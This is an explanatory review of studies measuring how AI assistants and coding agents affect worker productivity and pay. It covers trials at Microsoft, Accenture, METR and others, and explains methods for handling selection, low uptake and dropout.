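Most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people ran these sessions, alongside their other duties. The company also limited how many agents could have the tool. As a result, colleagues on the same team started at different times. The average share of a team with access grew from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. Managers decided who went to which session, and the AI company's staff said that managers spread each team across sessions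 to avoid disrupting service.

Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 0.8. After controlling for month and location, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.47, or 24% of the earlier average. When they compared each agent with that agent's own past and allowed for improvement with experience, the effect fell to 0.30, or 15%. The assistant therefore accounts for less than two fifths of the raw gap.

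The gains varied widely by prior skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. The way a study measures skill can produce part of a pattern like this, but the researchers checked for that and found no strong sign of it. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing.

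The design controls for fixed differences between agents, seasonal swings in demand and the ordinary benefits of practice. Four of the newer estimators gave similar results, so the problem with staggered rollouts doesn't seem to matter much here. The main remaining threat is that managers may have given early places to agents they expected to improve, perhaps because those agents were getting extra coaching. The estimate would then include that improvement.

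To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own start date with the date when anyone on their team first got access, which depends much less on a manager's opinion of that agent. The estimated effect on resolutions rose to 0.55 instead of falling, which is evidence against favouritism. But because the estimate nearly doubled under a reasonable change of method, the 15% figure is less certain than it appears.

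In August 2020 the company ran a pilot with about 50 agents and randomly assigned roughly half of them to AI. This could have settled the matter, but the researchers had no information on the control agents, so they had to compare the agents assigned to AI with everyone else who lacked it. The result was similar, though the comparison was no longer randomised.

Agents who followed the tool's suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, and those who followed them least gained 10%. The difference could be an effect of following good advice, but as the researchers acknowledge, it could equally be selection on gains, in which the agents who had most to gain from the suggestions chose to follow them.

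### More code, but not much more software

Resolving a customer's problem is close to what a support company sells, but writing a line of code is only an early step towards usable software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) also followed the later steps. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks the work of engineering teams, and covered 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted two kinds of AI at different times: assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and agents, which can carry out longer tasks semi-independently.

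After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) by 23%. The effects of assistants were smaller, at 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the one on commits was statistically significant. Firms record tasks in a tracking system and close each one when its code goes live. The number of closed tasks rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and for agents the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks did not seem to get bigger, judging by Chen and Stratton's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

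Code review appears to be holding the firms back. After the firms started using agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and colleagues sent back a larger share of changes for revision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a similar strain at one company that had told its developers to double their output. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more and more human reviews were approvals without a comment.

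Chen and Stratton's design removes lasting differences between firms and changes that affect all of them at once, but not whatever made a firm adopt when it did. They argue that legal and security checks take longer in some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, but Raymond and Dillon's results are a reason for caution. Using ordinary difference-in-differences around the date each firm bought Copilot, they found that hiring of technical staff fell by 5% while the number of technical staff rose by 2%. These estimates could be read as evidence that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, but neither is reliable, because the buyers had hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down in 2022, before Copilot for businesses existed.

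Raymond and Dillon used a better source of variation in Copilot adoption, the dates when GitHub's business customers review their contracts. These dates were set before Copilot launched, and the people who must approve new software are already meeting at review time. Among firms without Copilot, about 4% bought it in a typical month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. This implies a 29% fall in quarterly technical hiring among firms that bought Copilot because of the review (a complier effect).

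Firms with early and late reviews were alike in most respects, but they differed in size because GitHub's sales staff had signed up the biggest customers early in the year. In a placebo test, reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring. The results could still be biased if firms used reviews held after Copilot's release to buy something else that affected hiring. The study also measures employers' demand for programmers, not uplift, so it cannot be used to confirm or correct Chen and Stratton's figures for code.

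Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 individual programmers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active on GitHub on the same date a year earlier. Requiring both people to be active on the day helps with the problem of busy spells. Choosing controls from a year earlier avoids including programmers who use AI privately, and avoids comparing adopters with people who still haven't adopted, who may be less active.

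The table shows the gains they measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for AI autocomplete in 2022 and for agents that work alongside the programmer in 2025. The last column shows the results of applying their model of the production process to autocomplete.

| Stage of production | Agents, measured | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 228% | (starting point) |
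| Files changed | 187% | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 109% | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 20% | 10% | 9% |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

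θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the one before it, and σ how easily more of the earlier output can make up for a lack of human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. Two adjustable numbers can fit five results fairly easily, so the close match doesn't prove that human bottlenecks are the cause. Some of the extra lines may just be wordier code, for example.

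The researchers add together the gains from autocomplete, these agents and another kind that works unsupervised, and get totals of 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes the project and release figures as gains over developers who didn't use AI. That is not quite right for agents, because the control group for agents was working in 2024, when autocomplete and chatbots were already common.

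The percentages also give the same weight to someone who rarely codes as to someone who codes all day. If one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. This matters here because the least active quarter of agent users increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%.

Results for placebo tools indicate roughly how much selection remains. By weeks 21 to 30, commits were up 14% among new GitHub Pro subscribers, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as no lasting effect. They were up 23% among people who had started using Docker, a software-packaging tool that may really help them. The 109% increase for agents is far above both figures, but the 36% increase for autocomplete is much closer. A good part of the autocomplete increase could therefore be due to when people adopted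 it, although the researchers note that it is consistent with earlier field experiments. The comparison with the previous year also doesn't remove the effects of other changes on GitHub in the meantime.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps during their first three months has not increased. It therefore isn't clear that users have benefited from the extra software.

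### Faster work and unchanged pay

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study applies difference-in-differences to workers' earnings. It uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter most. The 2% limit on pay effects mentioned earlier comes from the latest version (March 2026). In the previous version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects larger than 1%.

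The design removes fixed differences between people and anything that affected a whole occupation, including the general slowdown in hiring. Users' pay had been growing slightly faster before chatbots, so the 2% bound also depends on subtracting that earlier trend. Without this step, the bound is 3%. The result was the same when the analysis used only differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which should have less to do with a worker's own ambition.

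The survey covered only people working in these occupations in June 2024, so its comparison of users with non-users would miss anyone who had already lost such a job to AI. A separate analysis fills this gap by following everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before chatbots arrived, including those who later left. Their hours changed similarly whether or not the employer encouraged chatbot use.

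Difference-in-differences also cannot detect an effect that users and non-users share. If chatbots had lowered everyone's pay by 5%, the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think a shared effect is unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all Danish earnings and hours, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

One study found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since late 2022, and that the earnings of those who had moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. This might be uplift, if chatbots help people do jobs for which they lack experience. But its survey asked about chatbot use after the moves, so people may instead have turned to chatbots because they were new to their jobs.

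Pay can stay flat even when AI brings large gains on particular tasks. The support agents spent their working day on the task their assistant had been trained for, whereas most Danish users applied general chatbots to parts of their jobs. A tool that raises output by 15% on a fifth of someone's work raises their total output by about 3%, which is also the average time saving in the 2025 version of the Danish study. If a third of that gain reached workers as pay, their earnings would rise by 1%, too little for the latest version of the study to detect.

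This arithmetic doesn't explain why pay was also flat among people who said they saved more than an hour a day. This may be partly because they spent the time on other work, as 85% of users reported doing. Over a third of the new tasks that chatbots created involved checking the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance, much as faster coding created more code to review. Some of this work falls on people who don't use chatbots, such as teachers who now have to look for AI-written homework.

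Employers may also keep the gains. Managers at the support company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20 to 40% of agents' pay, so faster agents could have earned more almost immediately, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no pay data to check this. Pay was flat for Danish teachers, whose centrally negotiated salaries leave little room to reward individual efficiency. But it was also flat for software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate their own salaries, so rigid pay scales cannot be the whole explanation. Some workers may be content to accept easier work instead of a raise.

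Or the reported time savings may be too high. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this explains everything, because 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not changed their earnings. But that only confirms the pay records, and people can report their pay correctly while overestimating how much time a chatbot saves them.

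## Randomised access at work, and workers who do not use it

A company can remove most of the selection in who adopts AI by assigning licences at random, but workers who get a licence may not use it. In September 2022 Microsoft offered a coding assistant to a random half of 1,746 developers, and only 8.5% of that half signed up in the first two weeks.

When some developers ignore the offer of the tool, researchers start from the intention-to-treat effect, which keeps everyone in their assigned group, and use it to estimate the tool's effect on people who used it because of the offer. Dropping those who ignored the offer and comparing the rest with the control group would bring back the selection that the lottery removed, because the remaining developers chose to sign up and nobody in the control group faced that choice.

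### From the offer to the tool

Suppose a firm offers an AI tool to a random half of its staff. In that half, 60% of people use the tool, compared with 10% of the other half, who may have private subscriptions. The half offered the tool produces 5% more than the other half, and this difference is the intention-to-treat effect.

The lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so in each group about 10% of people would use the tool with or without the offer, and 40% would ignore it either way. The offer changes nothing for these people, so the whole 5% gain must come from the other half of the staff, the compliers, who use the tool only if the firm offers it. To raise the average for all staff by 5%, the compliers must gain 10% on average.

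Write Z = 1 for people who got the offer and Z = 0 for the others, with Y for output and D for use as before. Then

complier effect = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0])

which here is 5% / (60% − 10%) = 10%. The percentage is relative to the control group's average, so if compliers normally produce less than their colleagues, they have gained more than 10% of their own output.

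The formula assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the tool, but training can break this assumption. Suppose everyone who gets the offer also attends a course on planning their work, which raises output by 2% whether or not they use the tool. The AI then accounts for only three of the five points, and compliers gain 6% from it. The formula still gives 10%, because the five points include the effect of the course, which the formula doubles along with the rest. The error grows as uptake falls. If the offer had raised use by only 10 points, the same course would add 20 points to the estimate. Extra attention from a manager could have the same effect as the course.

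The formula also assumes that the offer puts nobody off using the tool. Suppose 60% of staff take up the tool because of the offer and gain 10% in output, while the 10% who were already using it dislike being pushed, stop, and lose a gain of 30%. Use still rises from 10% to 60%, but output rises by only 3%. The formula gives 6%, which is less than either group gains from the tool. People probably rarely react this way to office software, so this assumption is usually easier to accept.

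Dividing by the gap in use between the groups also corrects for contamination of the control group. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers saved each participant's answer every minute and checked for signs of AI use, such as emojis, bullet points and sudden jumps in length. They estimated that 13% of the control group had used AI, leaving a gap in use of about 70 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 would make the estimated effect about 43% larger, but the researchers kept the undivided figure as their main result and described it as conservative.

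### Three trials with software developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Microsoft trial together with trials at the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. All three tested the autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023. The companies ran the trials to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and nobody registered the analysis in advance.

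The table shows the effects on the number of pull requests a developer submits per week, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 | 4,867 |
| Trial period | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | July – Dec 2023 | Sept – Oct 2023 | – |
| How the firm promoted Copilot | Emails | Emails, training, managers | Invitation only | – |
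| Effect of the offer | 3.9% (3.8) | 9.4% (9.7) | – | 4.7% (3.6) |
| Complier effect | 27.4% (12.9) | 17.9% (18.7) | 54.0% (42.6) | 26.1% (10.3) |
| Estimate without the lottery | 7.6% (2.5) | 52.7% (9.5) | 1.7% (2.5) | 6.2% (1.7) |

The pooled complier effect of 26% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46%. The interval is wide even with nearly 5,000 people in the study, because developers submitted no pull requests in most weeks and many of those with access did not use Copilot. At Microsoft, two reminder emails in February 2023 raised uptake to 42.5% within two weeks. By April, developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The manufacturer gave everyone access within six weeks and randomised only the order. At all three firms, about 30 to 40% of developers never tried the tool.

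Low uptake makes an effect on users harder to detect, because dividing by the difference in use between the groups magnifies the noise as much as the effect. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer of Copilot raised pull requests by 3.9%. The complier effect for the same weeks is 22%, which implies that use differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points on average. The standard error grows in proportion, from 3.8 to 22, so the evidence that Copilot had any effect is no stronger. With an 18-point gap, a trial needs about 30 times as many people as it would with full uptake to detect the same effect on users.

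To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues included later weeks and gave more weight to weeks in which use differed most between the groups. The weighting is sensible because weeks with almost no difference in use add mostly noise. Without it, the Microsoft estimate falls from 27.4% to 10.5%, and the pooled estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect.

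The estimates for the three companies differ widely, but given their standard errors this could easily be chance. The differences could also reflect the work itself, since Accenture's developers work on clients' live systems, often in less common programming languages, and submit far fewer pull requests. The way each firm promoted Copilot may also have changed who the compliers were. Microsoft's emails left developers free to sign up if they expected to benefit, while some Accenture developers may have signed up to please a manager. The complier effect is an average over whoever responds to a particular offer, so the same tool can have different complier effects at two companies even if it would help both workforces as a whole equally.

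Accenture's design also makes it harder to assume that offering Copilot affects developers' work only through their use of it. The training was about Copilot, so it probably did little for people who never opened it. Encouragement from managers is a more serious concern, because developers may do more when their boss takes an interest, whether or not they use Copilot. Builds, in which developers compile code to see whether it works, rose by 92% at Accenture, while the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and compiling them to check for errors.

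Accenture had run an earlier trial, which it abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Nobody had recorded which members of the control group used Copilot in the first months. If none of them did, the estimate is a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial lowers the pooled estimate from a 26% rise to a 21% rise.

The last row of the table shows what Cui and colleagues found when they ignored the lottery and used difference-in-differences on whoever adopted Copilot. These estimates have much smaller standard errors and would look more convincing on their own, but they are far below the experimental estimate at Microsoft and far above it at Accenture. Some of the discrepancy may be noise, and some may arise because people who adopt a tool without an invitation gain more or less than those who need one. A researcher with only the observational data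 would not have known whether to adjust the estimates up or down.

Demirer and colleagues used these trials to check their own matched-comparison estimates for autocomplete, which concern the same tool in the same period. The two sets of estimates agree only loosely. Commits rose by 14% and pull requests by 26% in the trials, compared with 36% and 11% in the matched comparison. Both trial estimates have standard errors of about 10 percentage points, so they are consistent with a wide range of effects.

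Cui and colleagues argue that the 26% effect on users is now a better guide for employers than the 4.7% effect of the offer, because many more developers use coding assistants than in 2022. That is right only if developers who started using them later gained as much as those who responded to the first emails.

### An office assistant in 66 firms

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a much broader trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into its email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Each firm could buy only 300 licences at the time and agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random. Microsoft's software recorded what workers did, but not what they wrote, for up to six months afterwards.

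Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. The offer of Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, and workers who used it regularly because of the offer saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before and took no longer to reply. They also gained four hours a week of "concentration time", which Dillon and colleagues define as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. This measure would tend to rise whenever people spent less time on email.

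Time in meetings did not change, even though meetings were where people used Copilot most. Workers with access attended slightly more large meetings, mainly in the first month, and Dillon and colleagues suspect that these were Copilot training sessions. If so, the offer included some training as well as a licence, but a few early sessions are unlikely to explain the drop in time spent on email, which lasted for months.

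Regular users finished documents that had several contributors about 73 hours sooner, a 25% reduction in the time from first edit to completion. For documents in general, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and people did not complete noticeably more of them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, describes a modest increase in the number of documents created.

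Dillon and colleagues think workers changed what they could change alone. Anyone can handle their email differently, but colleagues have to agree to shorten a meeting, and the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with these data. Results were similar for workers with more and fewer colleagues who had access, but even in the half with more, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average.

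The figure of 3.6 hours also depends on what counts as use. Dillon and colleagues defined users as people who opened Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The two estimates for email imply that the offer raised the share of such users by about 36 percentage points. But about 90% of those with a licence tried Copilot at least once, so if any use counts, the same 1.3 hours works out at about 1.4 hours per user. The 3.6-hour figure holds only if occasional users saved no time. If 54% of workers were occasional users who saved half an hour a week each, regular users would have saved 2.8 hours.

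The trial is good evidence that people with Copilot spent less time in their inboxes. It did not measure how much work people got done, so it cannot show what they achieved with the hours they saved. Both groups could also use ChatGPT.

### Heavy users and light users

Companies often evaluate a tool by comparing employees who use it a lot with those who seldom open it. This comparison is misleading even when the company assigned access at random. Suppose the invented firm of 100 workers gives AI to 25 strong and 25 weak workers, chosen at random. The strong workers use it every day and finish 11 tasks a week instead of 10. The weak workers ignore it and finish 6, as they would have anyway. Users therefore finish five more tasks a week than non-users, although AI adds only one. The control group also contains 25 strong workers, but usage records can't identify them because nobody in that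 group has AI.

In the office trial, participants with a licence used Copilot in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's employer predicted use far better than the worker's industry or earlier work habits, so comparing heavy with light users would partly have meant comparing companies. People who already spent more time in meetings also used Copilot more. Comparing workers by how much they used Copilot might therefore have suggested that it lengthens meetings, although comparing them by random assignment of licences showed no clear effect.

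Workers may also choose whether to use AI for each task. The e-commerce company Alibaba gave a random group of customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions, which the agents were free to ignore. Agents might use its suggestions mainly in easy chats, or only when they were stuck, and either habit would distort a comparison of chats with and without AI. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the random assignment to estimate both the effect of access and the complier effect. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

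### Coding agents

Companies have since moved from autocomplete to agents, and the large workplace estimates of agents' effects come mostly from people who chose to use them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company made two agents available, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who started using one in the second week of January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers predicted from the output of engineers who never used either tool.

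The same method found no effect at a placebo date in October 2025, but that does not rule out the possibility that the adopters were starting a busy project in January. Engineers who already submitted at least two pull requests a week were more likely than those who submitted none to try Copilot CLI and to keep using it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another, which removes lasting differences between people. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more when they used one on five days or more. But a person who takes three days off has fewer days to use an agent and will also merge less code, which would produce a rising dose-response curve even if agents were useless. A good placebo test would be to check whether engineers also merge more in weeks when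 they open their calendars on more days. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, describe the pattern as an association rather than a causal effect.

Comparing one agent with another raises the same difficulty. Engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks with Claude Code, but they may have used the two agents for different work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) makes a similar objection to studies of public code, where differences between agents combine the effects of the model, the tool and the people who chose it.

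With agents, "use" also covers a growing range of behaviour. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that at the company that told its developers to double their output, monthly spending on AI rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a complier effect is estimated by classifying people only as users or non-users, these two levels of use are treated as the same.

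Randomised trials of newer tools are under way. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial registration, describes a comparison of different ways to build and manage agents at a large company. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) registers a much larger trial at an Indian IT services firm, which has no results yet. It randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work for a day without AI, with a weaker Claude model, or with a choice of models that included stronger ones. Most people given AI for a day of set programming tasks will probably use it, so the effect of having access should be close to the effect of using it, though a day of set tasks differs from ordinary work.

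Employees in sales and other jobs that involve no coding all get AI. Bennett and colleagues assume these employees would score zero without it, so any gain for them will depend partly on that assumption. For the other employees, the firm withdrew existing AI tools without warning. Participants learned their group only when they first logged in, so being assigned to the group without AI could not lead anyone to stay away. The researchers expected about 5,000 people to attend.

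## Developers and tasks that drop out of a trial

METR ran two trials with open-source developers and gave them much more freedom than the Indian firm gave its employees. The developers chose their own tasks and knew in advance that they would do about half of them without AI. This seems to have caused little trouble in early 2025, but by the end of that year so many developers were refusing to take part or withholding tasks that METR no longer trusted its own estimate.

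### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When allowed to use AI, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

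The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the result by splitting the same work into more pieces, as it might in a trial that counts pull requests.

The estimate comes from this equation:

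log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39%). A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly bigger. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for these tasks and 106 for the others, and the equation adjusts for this difference.

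Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, a 20% cut would mean 80 minutes with it, but the trial's estimate is 119. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they were further off, expecting cuts of 39% and 38%.

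Developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, so those who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output, while developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and over half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Some found the work less tiring, which might be why it felt faster, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

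Developers generally overestimated how much time AI would save them, but they had some idea of where it would help most. They were not slowed down on the tasks where they had expected the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving fell.

The recordings also allow an estimate of the effect of using AI, rather than of being allowed to use it. Developers used no AI in 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and used it in about 6% of those where it was not. The rate of AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points between the two groups of tasks. Dividing the 19% effect by this difference, as in the complier formula, gives roughly 24%.

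### Objections to the slowdown

Unfamiliarity with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The only developer reported to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. After the paper came out, a second developer admitted misreporting their experience, which was over 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks brings the estimate for highly experienced users to about zero.

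The choice of developers and projects probably matters more. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew well, and they said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. Becker and colleagues accept that AI might greatly speed up work on a small new project or on unfamiliar code.

Developers may also have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast, although this could be due to chance. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, so extra work doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Errors in self-reported times don't explain it either, because the slowdown on the same tasks is 25% when timed from screen recordings and 24% when self-reported. The researchers could not rule out that developers saved their AI tasks for when they were tired.

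Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. Treating the developers, as well as the tasks, as a random sample makes the interval somewhat wider. The 20% saving that developers believed in is about five standard errors from the estimate, so the trial is stronger evidence against that saving than for any slowdown.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had switched to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. The trial had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

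| | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers' estimate went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. METR writes the second figure as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that AI saved time. This is easy to misread, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly reports that the estimate was "essentially unchanged".

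Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result is clear evidence of a gain. The change since the first trial is also hard to interpret, because six of the original 16 developers did not take part in the second. If they declined because they valued AI most, the change for all 16 would have been larger.

METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this belief mainly on conversations with developers and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The trial's several problems do not all bias the result in the same direction.

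Some developers refuse to join a trial because they would have to do half of their work without AI. If the people who expect the most from AI also gain the most, losing these developers makes the average gain look too small. Expectations are an imperfect guide, since developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. But they did correctly predict which tasks AI would help with more, so these refusals probably do bias the estimate downward, though by an unknown amount.

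Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the gain from AI look too small.

METR cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the two trials. Some developers who would have worked without AI for $150 presumably would not for $50, so the cut probably made both kinds of selection worse. It may also have put off developers with well-paid jobs, and nobody knows whether they gain more or less from AI than others. METR thinks rising expectations of AI drove more people away than the pay cut did, but both changed between the trials, so the results cannot separate their effects.

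**Unfinished tasks.** Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If people give up on tasks that turn out to be slow, the remaining tasks without AI are the quicker ones, and the estimated gain from AI is too small. If they skip short, dull tasks instead, the estimate is too large. Adjusting for how long each task was forecast to take helps, but it cannot correct for tasks that turn out to be harder than anyone expected.

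Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, such as a task with another agent, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. This could bias the estimated effect of AI in either direction. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 30 minutes of the developer's attention and another 60 minutes of waiting, which the developer spends on other work. Reporting 90 minutes makes the task look 50% longer with AI, while reporting 30 makes it look half as long.

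Developers also mentioned differences in the quality of the finished work, and some said agents had changed which tasks they attempted (task substitution). METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain. Refusals and withheld tasks support that conclusion, but unfinished tasks and unreliable timing could have made the gain look too large.

### Before and after the coin flip

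Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 routine tasks and 60% on the 40 that suit it well, so the average saving is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. The table shows the results a perfectly run trial would produce if the developer withheld some of those 40 tasks.

| Well-suited tasks withheld | Tasks in the trial | Average saving |
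|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| Half | 80 | 22.5% |
| All | 60 | 10% |

Each of these figures is correct for the tasks in the trial, because the coin flip still produces comparable groups. It would be a mistake to read the 10% as describing all the developer's work.

Withholding even a few long tasks can change a trial's result. If AI saves 10% of the time on ten two-hour tasks and cuts one other task from 20 hours to two, the total falls from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is only 10%.

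Dropping tasks after the coin flip causes a different problem, because it can leave the two groups with different mixtures of work. Suppose the developer submits every task, but routine tasks now take 60 minutes by hand and 54 with AI, while well-suited tasks take 160 minutes by hand and 64 with AI. With 30 routine and 20 well-suited tasks in each group, the averages are 100 minutes without AI and 58 with it, a saving of 42%. If the developer abandons all the well-suited tasks in the group without AI, that group's average falls to 60 minutes, and AI appears to save only 3%. This understates the saving for both the full set of tasks (42%) and the routine tasks alone (10%).

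How abandoned tasks affect the comparison depends on how long they would have taken by hand, as well as how much AI would have helped. If all 100 tasks had taken the same time by hand, abandoning some of them would not have changed the average time without AI, and the comparison would still have been valid.

### How much missing results could matter

Economists often respond to dropout by calculating the range of answers that the missing results allow. Charles Manski's method, from 1990, replaces every missing result with the lowest possible value, then with the highest. Suppose the developer in the last example abandons only ten of the 20 well-suited tasks without AI. The 40 finished tasks in that group average 85 minutes. If each abandoned task would have taken between 0 and 300 minutes, the average for all 50 is between 68 and 128 minutes. The average with AI is 58 minutes, so AI saves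 between 15% and 55%. This range includes the correct answer of 42%, but it is very wide.

David Lee's 2009 method usually gives a narrower range, but it relies on an assumption and estimates the saving only for tasks that the developer would finish with or without AI. It assumes that assignment affects dropout in only one direction, which here means that the developer would also finish with AI any task they would finish without it. The AI group's 50 finished tasks must then include about ten that the developer would have abandoned without AI, although nobody can tell which. Lee's method removes the ten slowest, then puts them back and removes the ten fastest. The remaining 40 average 56.5 minutes in the first case and 59 in the second, which is between 31% and 34% less than the 85 minutes without AI. The range does not include 42% because it covers only the tasks that would be finished either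 way.

Manski's method can be applied to METR's first trial, where developers did not finish seven tasks assigned without AI and six assigned with it. If the finished tasks averaged 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, to match the main estimate, and no task could take more than 300 minutes, then filling in the missing times with extreme values gives a slowdown from AI of between 2% and 35%, before allowing for chance. Under these assumptions, the 13 unfinished tasks could not have turned a speed-up into a slowdown.

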